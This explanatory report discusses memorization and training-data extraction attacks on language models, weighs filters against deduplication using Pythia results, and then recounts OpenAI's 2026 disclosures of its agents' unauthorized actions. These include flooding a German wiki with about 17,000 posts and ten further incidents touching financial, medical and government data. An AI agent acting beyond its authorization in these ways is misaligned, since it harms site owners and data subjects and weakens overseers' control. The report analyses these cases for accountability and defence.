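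The argument is therefore convincing for models trained on sensitive data, but much less so where the possible harm is small. A hospital should not rely on a prompt filter to protect patient records inside a model. But if an attack extracts only a model's last layer, or terms of service that anyone can read online, making it slower and more expensive may be enough.

The argument also doesn't justify leaving a known attack open. A filter that takes five days to build protects people during the months or years that a better repair might take. Problems arise when a provider stops working on the flaw once the filter is in place, or describes the flaw as fixed when it has blocked only one way of exploiting it.

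### What a deeper repair would require

The leak had two causes, memorization and divergence, and removing either would have stopped it. Researchers have proposed a correction inside the model that should prevent divergence on repeated words, but they have shown it working on only a couple of prompts. It would not stop fine-tuning attacks or book extraction, which do not involve divergence. To prevent all of these, a provider would have to reduce how much text the model memorizes.

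The obvious method is *deduplication*, or removing repeated text before training. Models are much more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in their training data, so leaving only one copy should help. The Pythia models allow a direct test because their developers trained some on the ordinary data and others on the same data with duplicates removed. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens with each kind.

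| Model | Share of output copied | Distinct 50-token sequences found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

Deduplication lowered the estimated total by only 5 percent in the smaller model and by almost nothing in the larger one, and both deduplicated models copied a larger share of their output. The estimated totals are also uncertain, because the same method badly underestimated the total for GPT-Neo.

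The researchers think the deduplication was too coarse. Removing duplicate documents eliminates a second copy of a web page, but not a legal notice that appears at the bottom of a thousand different pages. Removing repeated passages from otherwise different documents might work better, but the Pythia experiment did not test this.

There is better evidence that models can memorize less without losing much accuracy. Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B are about the same size and similarly accurate, yet Mistral produced 13 times as many distinct memorized sequences. Part of this gap may be because the researchers' nine-terabyte collection was more similar to Mistral's training data, but they doubted that this explained all of it.

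Memorization also uses some of a model's capacity. GPT-Neo 6B could reproduce nearly a gigabyte of its training text, although the whole model compresses to a few gigabytes. The researchers estimated that verbatim text took up about 10 percent of its capacity, but they did not know whether the model would be better or worse without it. If the memorized text helps a model with other tasks, removing it would make the model worse at them, and companies will be slower to remove it.

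A provider can also train for fewer passes over the same data, but small, cheap models would then lose some of the performance they gain from heavy training.

Testing the base model can show a provider how much text it has memorized while there is still time to change the training, though it does not remove any of that text. This would have helped with ChatGPT, because the standard completion test found most of the leaked passages only in the instruct model. Nasr and colleagues point out that OpenAI's public descriptions of GPT-4 and of Copilot, a coding assistant, both include a privacy analysis, and they suspected that OpenAI had also examined gpt-3.5-turbo before its release. If OpenAI ran the usual tests on the finished chat model, it would have missed the problem.

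### OpenAI's reports on its own models

In autumn 2026, OpenAI published a series of reports on failures of its own models. The cases mostly concern AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They involve unauthorized actions, not leaked training data, but they raise the same questions about how soon a company tells others and what it changes.

OpenAI's new policy came after outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that the company's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. People had made only about 20 edits there in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Someone had deleted the agents' pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history.

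OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident publicly. Nolan (2026) criticised the company in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* for keeping quiet about it for weeks. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had regarded the episode as similar to other misbehaviour it had already described. It added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases, and promised to write one.

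OpenAI published reports of six more incidents on 16 September. Forlini (2026) writes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that these were the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reported that OpenAI would track such behaviour more closely.

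Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

A company that discovers an incident late needs better monitoring, while one that knows about it and says nothing needs a rule about when to disclose incidents. The wiki case is mainly an example of the second problem, because OpenAI's own statement shows that it had already looked at the incident and decided how to classify it. OpenAI was right that no common standard existed, but it did not need one to tell the public that its agents had filled somebody else's website with posts.
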